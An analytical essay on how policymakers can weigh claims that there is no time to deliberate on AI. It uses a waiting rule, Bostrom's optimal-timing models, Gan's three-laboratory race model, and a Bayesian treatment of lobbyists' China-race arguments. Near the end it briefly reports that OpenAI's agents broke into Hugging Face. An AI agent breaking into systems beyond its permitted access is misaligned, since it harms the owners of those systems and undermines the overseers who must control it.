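In the debate over AI, each side says the loss it fears is irreversible. Those who want speed say that waiting risks losing a lead that can't be regained, while those who want a slowdown say that building risks a permanent loss of control. Wanting to "keep our options open" therefore doesn't favour either side until someone shows which loss is harder to reverse.

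Waiting also loses its advantage when people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody can tell whether the rock holds enough oil without drilling. Amodei argues similarly that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak. Fisher and Hanemann agree that such cases strengthen the argument for some development, but they ask how much development the information requires. An oil company can drill exploratory wells without building a full set of platforms. Similarly, a laboratory may need to build a powerful model to learn how to control it, but that doesn't mean it needs to release the model to millions of people.

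Acting later may also be possible but less beneficial. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much of the same benefit a similar act could still bring later, at a similarly low risk of harm. The answer is usually part of it. If tighter chip controls would still secure three-quarters of their benefit after six months of hearings, waiting would lose the other quarter, and only that quarter counts as a reason for haste.

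### A rule for acting before deliberation ends

A simple rule combines these considerations for an act that nobody can fully undo. It uses five quantities:

- *r* is the chance that deliberation would show the act to be a mistake.
- *M* is the cost of that mistake.
- *L* is the loss if the window closes before anyone takes a sound action.
- *h* is the closing rate, the chance per month that the window closes, given that it is still open.
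- *d* is the number of months that deliberation takes.

People who act at once suffer M whenever deliberation would have stopped them, so their average loss is r × M. People who wait suffer L only if the act was sound, which has a chance of 1 − r, and the window closes before they finish. The chance that the window stays open for d months is e to the power of −hd. Waiting is therefore better if

r × M > (1 − r) × L × (1 − e^(−hd)).

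Suppose there is a 10% chance that three months of deliberation would expose a mistake. The table shows how quickly the opportunity to act must be disappearing to justify skipping that deliberation.

| Cost of the mistake | Break-even closing rate | Chance of closing within three months | Average time until closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the loss (M = 2L) | 8.4% a month | 22% | 1 year |
| Equal to the loss (M = L) | 3.9% a month | 11% | 2 years |
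| A fifth of the loss (M = 0.2L) | 0.75% a month | 2% | 11 years |

The last row describes a mostly reversible act, such as requiring licences for chip rentals for 90 days. If the requirement proves mistaken, officials can drop it, and the harm is three months of paperwork and lost business. They can justify it even if the window for acting will probably stay open for years. Publishing the full details of a powerful model belongs in the first row or above it, because nobody can take the copies back. Reversible measures therefore need far less proof of urgency than irreversible ones. To justify the act in the table that would do the most harm if mistaken, the window must be closing 11 times as fast as it must be for the act that would do the least.

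Only the ratio of M to L matters, so describing the stakes as enormous does not by itself prove that there is no time to deliberate. Someone who says that losing to China would be a catastrophe is raising L. But if they propose skipping safety tests, and a resulting mistake could also be a catastrophe, M rises too. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, they still have to show that the window is closing at about 4% a month.

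The rule's result also depends on how long deliberation takes. With M equal to L, a one-month review is worthwhile if the window is closing at a rate below about 12% a month, but a year-long review is worthwhile only if the rate is below about 1%. Shortening the review without making it useless therefore raises the rate at which waiting is still worthwhile, which is the premise about shortcuts from the start of the analysis. A three-month review with a 30% chance of exposing a mistake, instead of 10%, is worthwhile even when the window is closing at 18% a month.

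If r × M is larger than (1 − r) × L, the inequality holds at every closing rate. At r = 0.1, this happens when a mistake would do more than nine times as much harm as losing the window. It is then better to let the window close than to act without further evidence, even if it is certain to close tomorrow.

The rule uses a constant closing rate, which suits a rival's possible breakthrough but not a summit on a known date. For a summit, the last bracket becomes the chance that the date comes before deliberation ends. The rule also omits losses that build up while the window is still open. If each month of delay adds a loss of 1% of L, the break-even rate for M = L falls from 3.9% to about 2.9%.

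Its weakest assumption is that people will reverse a reversible act. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that governments might present a pause in AI development as brief and then extend it indefinitely. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but, at the edge, keeps deciding to do it in a moment. Each time a pause is due to end, officials may think it prudent to add another year. Anyone who assigns a measure a low M because it is temporary should therefore explain what will end it.

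### Whether a lost lead can be regained

For claims about a race, L depends mainly on whether a country or company that loses the lead can win it back. Suppose that losing the lead permanently does 100 units of harm, losing it temporarily does 5, and a mistaken hasty act does 10. If every lost lead is permanent, L is 100, and the rule justifies haste at a closing rate of only 0.37% a month. If one lost lead in ten is permanent, L is 14.5, and the rate has to be 2.7%, about seven times as high. The numbers are invented, but they show how much these arguments depend on whether the loss is permanent.

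The evidence so far suggests that AI developers who fall behind can recover lost ground. Google lost the lead to OpenAI but was soon competing again, and Chinese developers have cut their lag from 14 months to well under a year. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months. When the field is this close, a laboratory that falls to second place for a quarter has suffered an ordinary commercial setback.

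Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology in which being first seemed decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one based on an American design that its spies had obtained. That monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage weapon three years later. Espionage helped the Soviet programme catch up, roughly as distillation is supposed to help Chinese AI laboratories, though the Soviet Union also needed a vast industrial effort of its own.

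The comparison has a serious weakness, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better one. If this help speeds up research enough, the first laboratory to benefit might get further and further ahead of the others, which is part of Anthropic's case for securing a lead now.

If two laboratories have equal resources and go through the same stages of progress, one six months after the other, the follower reaches every stage exactly six months late, however fast progress becomes. But as progress speeds up, more of it fits into those six months. If AI has made research five times as fast for the whole of that period, the leader is ahead by work that would take 30 months at today's pace. A six-month lead that once mattered little may then be a military advantage.

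A compounding lead becomes permanent only if something else keeps the follower from catching up. The leader might use its advantage to stop the follower, for example by sabotaging its data centres, or it might use revenue from its better models to buy more chips. The follower might also lose access to whatever it was copying. Other factors can limit the lead. A leader that sells its models gives its rivals some of the same help with research, and experiments need chips however clever the researchers are.

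If superior resources were already compounding leads, the lag in general capabilities should be growing as AI takes over more research. The lag shows no clear trend, although companies' unreleased models could hide one. It is still reasonable to forecast that leads will compound at a later stage, and someone who expects that stage soon has a reason to set L high. Faster research also raises M, because it leaves a laboratory less time to notice that it has lost control.

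### Bostrom's argument for a short delay

Some losses from waiting would occur even without rivals. About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He thinks building it is more like having bypass surgery for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient that day, but without it the daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up, so the patient may reasonably wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not indefinitely.

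He evaluates the choice from a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, people alive today live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, their yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of catastrophe. This is true for any x below about 97%.

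That cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the average remaining life by only 20 years, to 60, the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. The 97% figure is also for a choice between launching now and never launching, which few people are asking about.

Bostrom's next model allows for delay. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the present rate of 2.5% a year. A year's wait therefore costs each person roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and buys a lower chance of dying because of it. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

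(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and s is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is 0.105, and the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to get there but not the level itself.

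Putting numbers into the formula gives the following best delays.

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years. In the row for a 50% risk, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When research removes 90% of the risk each year, most of the risk is gone within two years, and further waiting loses more lives than it saves. When research removes only 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point but carries a 2.5% chance of dying, so waiting is never worthwhile. The longest delays come in between, where progress takes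 years but still reduces the risk enough to justify the deaths during the wait. On this model, someone who thinks that safety research is nearly hopeless should want to launch at once, unless the starting risk is extremely high.

Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, which lengthens the delays because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens them. Larger improvements shorten them further, but the effect levels off, so a life 1,000 times as good gives much the same delay as a more modest improvement. A person who cares more about the next ten years than about ten extra years at the age of 1,390 waits longer. None of these changes lengthens the typical delay from years to many decades.

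Bostrom's more important refinement is to separate the time before anyone can build the system from the time between building and releasing it. Researchers can learn much more from the system itself than from weaker ones, so he expects a burst of safety progress lasting weeks to months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. If so, the best plan usually includes a pause of months or a few years after the system exists, and sometimes faster development beforehand, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A society that can delay for only a limited time would then do best to delay when researchers would learn the most.

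The last of Bostrom's models includes option value again. The decision-maker no longer knows how dangerous the system is, and starts by treating seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely. The system is tested each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals the remaining risk. The best policy is then to launch soon if the tests go well and to keep working if they don't, which no fixed launch date allows. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

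His argument gives less support to hurried decisions than its tone suggests. His basic model has no deadline. Delay does terrible harm at a steady rate, since about 15 million people die in any three months, and the model weighs that harm against the same people's chance of surviving the launch. With an initial 20% risk of catastrophe, three months of deliberation are worthwhile if they lower the risk by about half a percentage point. A claim that there is no time even for that needs some further reason, such as a rival or a technical threshold.

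### Objections to the model

In his sharply critical essay *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations. Extinction would prevent everyone who might otherwise live later from existing, a loss that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future people, for later work. He also says that his models alone don't support any particular policy. He has since added that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, but thinks it worth working out as one part of a fuller view. Haggstrom regards the paper's disclaimer as a deniability clause. He writes that the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the question first.

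Bostrom's model can include the value of humanity's survival beyond the present generation by adding one term, which waiting doesn't reduce. Without that term, the best delay is 9.4 years when the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay rises to 17 years if humanity's survival counts for as much as 1,400 years of life per person now alive, and to 39 years if it counts for ten times as much. These figures assume that nothing else destroys civilisation in the meantime, but even a modest concern for descendants overturns the finding that delays should be short.

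Haggstrom also argues that most people would not take the gamble. He thinks they would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence, and observes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient consents and risks only one life. Bostrom acknowledges that interests differ and that people's stated preferences may not match what would be good for them. By his formula, if research removes 10% of the risk a year, a person with ten years left should accept a launch at a risk of 48%, and a person with 60 years left should wait until it is 13%. No launch date suits both, and the paper offers no procedure for choosing one on their behalf.

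Other critics argue that if ordinary medicine, or AI too weak to be dangerous, could slow ageing, then refusing to launch would not be a death sentence for everyone now alive. Bostrom accepts the principle. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would cause fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. A smaller improvement, doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years, lengthens the 9.4-year delay to about 15. The critics complain that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although he models the speed of safety research in detail. He has replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that social obstacles hinder preserving people at low temperatures for later revival. Those are reasons for a low estimate, but he still doesn't give one.

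The model also allows only two outcomes, a long life for everyone or death for everyone. Bostrom gives life after a launch a positive value, so the model omits a launch that leaves people alive under a permanent tyranny. Including such outcomes would favour waiting. He also points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, and including that outcome would favour launching sooner.

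Bostrom himself has reservations about what would happen if real governments tried to choose a date. A pause could push work into secret programmes or the military, or let better chips accumulate so that progress is explosive when it resumes. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help. In that case, people who act on a false alarm about safety lose the option they wanted to protect, and that loss belongs in M even if the pause lasts only three months.

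He considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use some of its lead for extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can't last longer than the lead, so where leads are a few months long, it can be only a fraction as long as the delays in his tables.

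## Who gains from the claim and who pays if it is wrong

The waiting rule weighs the harm from a hasty mistake against the loss from a closed window as if the same people would bear both. With AI, different people usually bear them. A company that persuades Congress to drop a safety test saves time and money, while the people harmed by the untested system suffer the consequences. A closing-window claim can therefore look sound to the person making it and unsound to the people who would be harmed if it is wrong, even when they agree on every fact.

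### Who bears each error

People who hear that there is no time to deliberate can wrongly believe it and act in haste, or wrongly dismiss it and deliberate until the option is gone. In AI, both errors are possible whether the claim is used to urge faster development or a rapid slowdown.

| | False alarm: a needless rush to speed up | Missed deadline: a rival takes the lead | False alarm: a needless slowdown | Missed deadline: developers lose control |
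|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and investors | Gain, unless an accident follows | Lose customers and influence | Lose revenue, perhaps their lead | Lose what they invested, perhaps their lives |
| Workers | Have less time to adapt | Lose some jobs and income to the rival | Have more time to adapt, but wait for better pay | Share the catastrophe |
| Patients | May get treatments earlier | Lose little if the rival sells the same treatments | Get treatments later, some too late | Share the catastrophe |
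| Other countries | Share the danger without a vote | Depends which leader they would rather have | Wait longer for the benefits | Share the catastrophe |
| Later generations | Inherit any permanent damage | Lose if the lead proves permanent | Lose little if the slowdown ends | May never exist |

A needless slowdown immediately costs laboratories and their investors sales. They lose nothing from a needless rush unless something goes wrong, and even then a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm its system does. They therefore have more financial reason to fear slowing down than speeding up.

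The strongest counterweight to this suspicion of industry is that patients also lose from delay, and they have no financial stake in AI companies. About 15 million people die in any three months, so that is the most deaths a three-month slowdown could cause. The true number would be much smaller, since AI would prevent only some of those deaths and most treatments would still need trials. But companies are better placed to lobby against a delay, because they can measure the revenue they lose, while nobody can identify the patients who would die.

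People can disagree tenfold about urgency without anyone lying. Suppose a mistake would do as much harm as missing the window, and three months of deliberation have a 10% chance of exposing it. By the waiting rule, the public should skip the deliberation only if the window is closing at about 3.9% a month or faster. An executive whose company would bear a tenth of the harm from a mistake, but all of the loss from missing the window, would gain from skipping it at about 0.4% a month or faster.

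### Three laboratories and one prize

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how such a split affects the speed of a race. In the model, three laboratories share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for one commercial prize. Each divides its compute among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The race spans what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate the programming behind machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

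In the model, delay gives safety research time to add knowledge, which lowers the danger at every later stage, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total danger after both effects are counted. Gan measures total danger by adding up the monthly rate of catastrophe, so a rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. With all three laboratories racing, the total is 1.39, a 75% chance. One more month of delay by all three would lower the total by 0.083, which makes the value of a month 8.3%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 73%.

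A laboratory that delays alone removes only its own third of this danger, about 2.75%. That makes its rivals safer by the same amount, but it counts only the protection for its own future profits. On the other side of its accounts, arriving a month sooner gains it 0.25% from having the profits earlier and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the prize. The two sides balance, so no laboratory wants to slow down. In general, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

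N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. A common rule that binds all three laboratories changes nobody's odds, so the three together would accept another month whenever its value is at least r, which is 0.25%.

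| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One laboratory adopts the common rule's share alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |

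Gan labels these inputs as assumed scenarios, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to match. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the 69 months is a result. The 0.06% share is larger than it sounds, because compute in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months, that share is more than all the compute a laboratory had at the start.

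The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the value of a month falls to 1.7%, and the common rule gives about 48 months with a 4% chance of catastrophe. If racing carries less than about a 12% chance, no value of κ makes laboratories race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%, though he argues that the figure should be higher for a takeoff at full speed. The results also depend on safety research continuing to produce useful knowledge at a steady rate. Otherwise, delay would only increase exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

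Despite these doubts, a company's reasons for hurrying still differ from everyone else's. Of the 2.75% that a laboratory gains by arriving a month earlier, 2.5 points come from taking the prize away from another laboratory, and the public gains nothing from that because one of the three wins it anyway. When an executive says that the company would lose too much by slowing down, that may be true and still give legislators no reason to hurry. It may even be a reason for a rule that slows every laboratory. Without such a rule, a single laboratory that holds back achieves 27% of what the rule would. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, leaves each free to choose its speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race. If every laboratory used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because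 laboratories that feel safer race faster.

The reasoning doesn't transfer directly to countries. An American patient may not care whether Anthropic or OpenAI wins the market, but Anthropic holds that everyone should care whether democracies or the Chinese Communist Party lead in AI. If that is right, hurrying to win the contest between countries does more than take business from a competitor. Gan leaves foreign rivals out. A rule that added 51 months to American development would cause a delay several times longer than today's lead, so the row with a 12-month limit is closer to anything Washington could consider, though even 12 months is longer than the current lead.

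Gan also leaves out all losses to people outside the laboratories. His common rule is the pace the three companies would choose for themselves if they could bind one another, and it gives no weight to the other people a catastrophe would kill or to patients waiting for treatments. Counting those other deaths would favour an even slower pace, while counting the patients would favour a faster one.

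### What an interested party's word is worth

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that some window is really closing, and then the head of a laboratory tells her that it is. How far this should move her depends on how much likelier he is to say it when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If p is her starting probability, a the chance that he makes the claim when it is true and b the chance that he makes it when it is false, she should end at

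p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Out of 100 such occasions, suppose the window is closing on 20. With a at 0.9, he says so on 18 of them. On the other 80, his company would still profit from haste, and with b at 0.6 he makes the same claim on 48. Since 18 of his 66 claims are true, hearing one should raise the senator's probability that the window is closing from 20% to 27%.

If people must give something up to make the claim, fewer of them make it falsely. If b falls to 0.1, he makes the claim on only eight of the 80 occasions when it is false, so 18 of 26 claims are true and the senator should put its probability at 69%. She has learned nothing new about China or AI, and her estimate changes only because he must now give something up to make the claim.

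A speaker's interest in a claim can make their testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence against the claim. If the speaker would make the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, a senator who was 20% confident in it should stay at 20%. Someone who reasons that China must be far behind because the AI companies are warning about it has gone below 20% without any evidence. That would be justified only if the companies were more likely to raise the alarm when it was false.

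Silence can be more informative than speech. In the first example, the executive keeps quiet on two of the 20 occasions when the window is closing and on 32 of the 80 when it isn't, so a senator who hears nothing should put the chance that it is closing at about 6%. Repeated claims add less than they seem to when they come from the same source. Three executives making independent claims would raise her estimate to 46%, but three with the same interest and the same briefing paper would leave it not far above 27%.

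Economists call a message that costs nothing to send cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such a message when the speaker knows more and wants a slightly different outcome. Suppose a company knows how urgent a problem is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the government knows only that every level is equally likely. The government wants its response to match the true level, while the company wants a response five points higher. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because the government would expect it to exaggerate and the company, knowing that, would exaggerate more.

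Crawford and Sobel showed that the company can at best tell the government which of a few ranges the level falls in. If the company wants a response five points higher than the government does, there are three ranges, from 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. The ranges widen in the direction the company prefers, so "very urgent" covers more than half the scale, and the government should respond to it as if the level were 73. If the company wanted a response more than 25 points higher, the government could learn nothing from what it said. An official can learn a lot from an adviser who wants nearly what the public wants, but the adviser's most alarming claims will still be the least precise.

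### The China argument in Washington

Whether 0.6 is a fair guess depends on how readily people with a stake claim urgency when no particular opportunity is closing, and lobbying gives some idea of that. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, traces the race argument from 2017 onwards. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, he said that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website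 warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". SB 1047 was a Californian bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reports that opponents made the same argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Arbel and Tokson also cite the campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in which a trade association, a lobbyist and a series of advertisements appealed to the race with China.

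A privacy law and a pre-release test would affect frontier development in different ways, and some of these bills would hardly have affected it at all. People who raise the same objection to all of them would probably raise it to the next one too, whether or not it would slow development. This is good evidence that b is high. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

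The clearest case is from 2017, when Sam Altman, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Many people who made such claims also profited from them. Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal, while both were urging more military spending on AI to counter China. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer also lists David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

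In the debate over selling chips to China, three executives have appealed to the national interest, and each favors the policy that suits their company. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese laboratories, said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded Trump to drop a ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American designs. AMD and Nvidia would both like to sell to Chinese laboratories.

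At most one side of that dispute can be right about the chips, so at least one interested party is wrong, sincerely or not. One side may well be right, but we can't tell which from the parties' interests.

*Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (Irish Tech News) describes a study that found 249 cases fitting patterns of corporate capture, in which companies bend regulators or public debate to their own ends. One of the two most common patterns was the narrative that regulation stifles innovation. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report that critics accuse promoters of that narrative of exaggerating China's abilities and serving technology companies and defence contractors. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers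 to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

All of these investigators looked for people using the China argument and found them. They didn't count the times companies could have used it and didn't, so we can't estimate b from their findings. The findings also have no bearing on a. If China were about to overtake the United States, the same companies would say the same things, with better reason.

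The critics have interests as well, and Transformer discloses its own. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls. A reader who is skeptical of Andreessen Horowitz's website should be somewhat skeptical here too. The article's evidence about China calls for less skepticism because anyone can check it. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and its government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. This is evidence against a state-run race to build artificial general intelligence, though the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it.

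In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) examines the assumptions behind deregulation rather than the motives of its advocates. The case for it assumes that speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down appreciably, and that a faster country is a safer one. He finds all three doubtful. In terms that fit Gan's, he describes the advocates as believing that each extra month of speed helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. None of the lobbyists these writers quote gives a figure for the value of a month.

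### Motives for slowing down

The same test applies to people who want AI slowed, and Amodei is the obvious example. His company, Anthropic, was preparing to go public when he published his essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was also winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and talk of a $30 trillion market. He calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", since it would impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

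A warning could help a company in that position in several ways. Investors may take a warning that a product is dangerously powerful as evidence that it is powerful. Quartz read an earlier Amodei essay partly as a "positioning statement" that presented his company as the only one worrying out loud. A rule that slows every company equally also protects whoever is in front. The chip controls Amodei asked for in September are much the same as those his company asked for in May, when it was arguing for a longer lead instead of a slower pace. Because the demand stayed much the same while the argument for it changed, it deserves separate scrutiny, and it would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors under either argument.

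Gan's model suggests a less cynical reading of the same facts. By his formulas, if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, each laboratory's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. If the chance is 25%, the payoff is about a fifth higher. A laboratory that believes in the danger therefore gains from a rule that binds everyone, and its call for one is both sincere and in its own interest. A mid-ranked laboratory that didn't believe in the danger would have no reason to ask for the rule. A leader's call is weaker evidence of belief in the danger, because a leader might want the rule anyway.

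This also means that a company gives up very little by calling for someone else to act. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing publicly while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. When a company asks for rules in an essay but fights them in a statehouse, its spending supports the second position.

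Campaigners who have no commercial interest also come under suspicion. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report that found influence operations linked to China in American debates about AI, and connects them to opposition to data centres. The report may be accurate, but OpenAI wants data centres. Even if it is accurate, a foreign government's support for the campaign would not show that residents are wrong about their water supply, just as Andreessen Horowitz's money does not refute the case against SB 1047.

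### Acts that cost something

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Resigning from a leading laboratory is a large sacrifice, and few people would make it to promote a danger they didn't believe in. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less by speaking, though few employers welcome such statements.

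Giving something up to make a claim shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. Suppose every insider who warns of the danger is sincere, but insiders come to believe in it 90% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. The senator who starts out thinking the danger is 20% likely should then move to 36%, not 69%. The 40% is invented, but there are reasons not to set it too low. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and a resignation makes headlines while thousands of colleagues stay in their jobs without any coverage.

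For a company, the comparable act is to stop earning or stop building. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios. By Gan's rough estimate, a laboratory that falls a month behind two equal rivals sees its chance of winning the prize drop from 33.3% to 31.7%. Together with the delay in its profits, this costs it about 2.75% of its expected stake, or nearly $14 billion for a laboratory worth $500 billion. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to spend that much on appearances.

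A company gives up less by pausing if the pause brings other benefits. After a public break-in, it might pause to repair its security, reassure customers or head off regulators and lawsuits, and it would have done much of this even without fearing a larger catastrophe. It also gives up less by pausing some of its training than by pausing all of it. So OpenAI's decision is decent evidence that its managers thought the immediate problem serious, and weaker evidence for any claim about when AI will escape control altogether. A pause before any incident, while rivals carried on, would be far more convincing.

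By this standard, Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators is a sacrifice, since they might find embarrassing faults, but a much smaller one than losing a month of progress. Postponing the share sale would have been a bigger sacrifice. His not doing so leaves listeners without that evidence of his sincerity. It doesn't show that he is insincere, because a listing can pay for safety research and a laboratory that runs out of money has no influence.

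Much the same goes for people on the other side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which committed him to nothing. He was also rejecting a proposal that few people make, since, as Astral Codex Ten observes, most of those who discuss a pause want a mutual one. An official who believed that a Chinese lead would be the worst outcome could show it by accepting a cost, such as giving up the revenue from chip sales to China, of which the administration planned to take 15%.

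### Who has to prove what

Amodei "was calling for safety regulation long before he was in a position of power", as Alberto writes, and a company's need to satisfy investors doesn't stop its chief executive caring about other things. This defence is fair but limited. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company may still be right about its drug. Excluding people with a stake in AI from the debate would also be a mistake, because few well-informed people would be left. Staff at the laboratories have seen models that nobody else has tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he has information that a law professor lacks.

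When a witness is well informed but has a stake in the claim, it is sensible to ask for the underlying evidence. A benchmark result that outsiders can reproduce is equally good evidence whoever supplies it, so the witness's stake stops mattering once others can check the result. A senator who starts with a 20% credence that the window is closing needs evidence four times as likely if it is closing as if it is open to reach even odds. If an executive would say the window is closing with probability 0.9 when it is and 0.6 when it is not, his word alone supplies a factor of 1.5. His evidence has to supply the remaining factor of about 2.7, which should not be difficult if he has seen what he says he has seen.

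Some evidence has to stay secret because it would help attackers or competitors, but the claimant can still show it to officials with the right clearance. A claimant who declines to do even that gives listeners reason to doubt the claim, since someone with convincing evidence and much to gain would normally want to use it.

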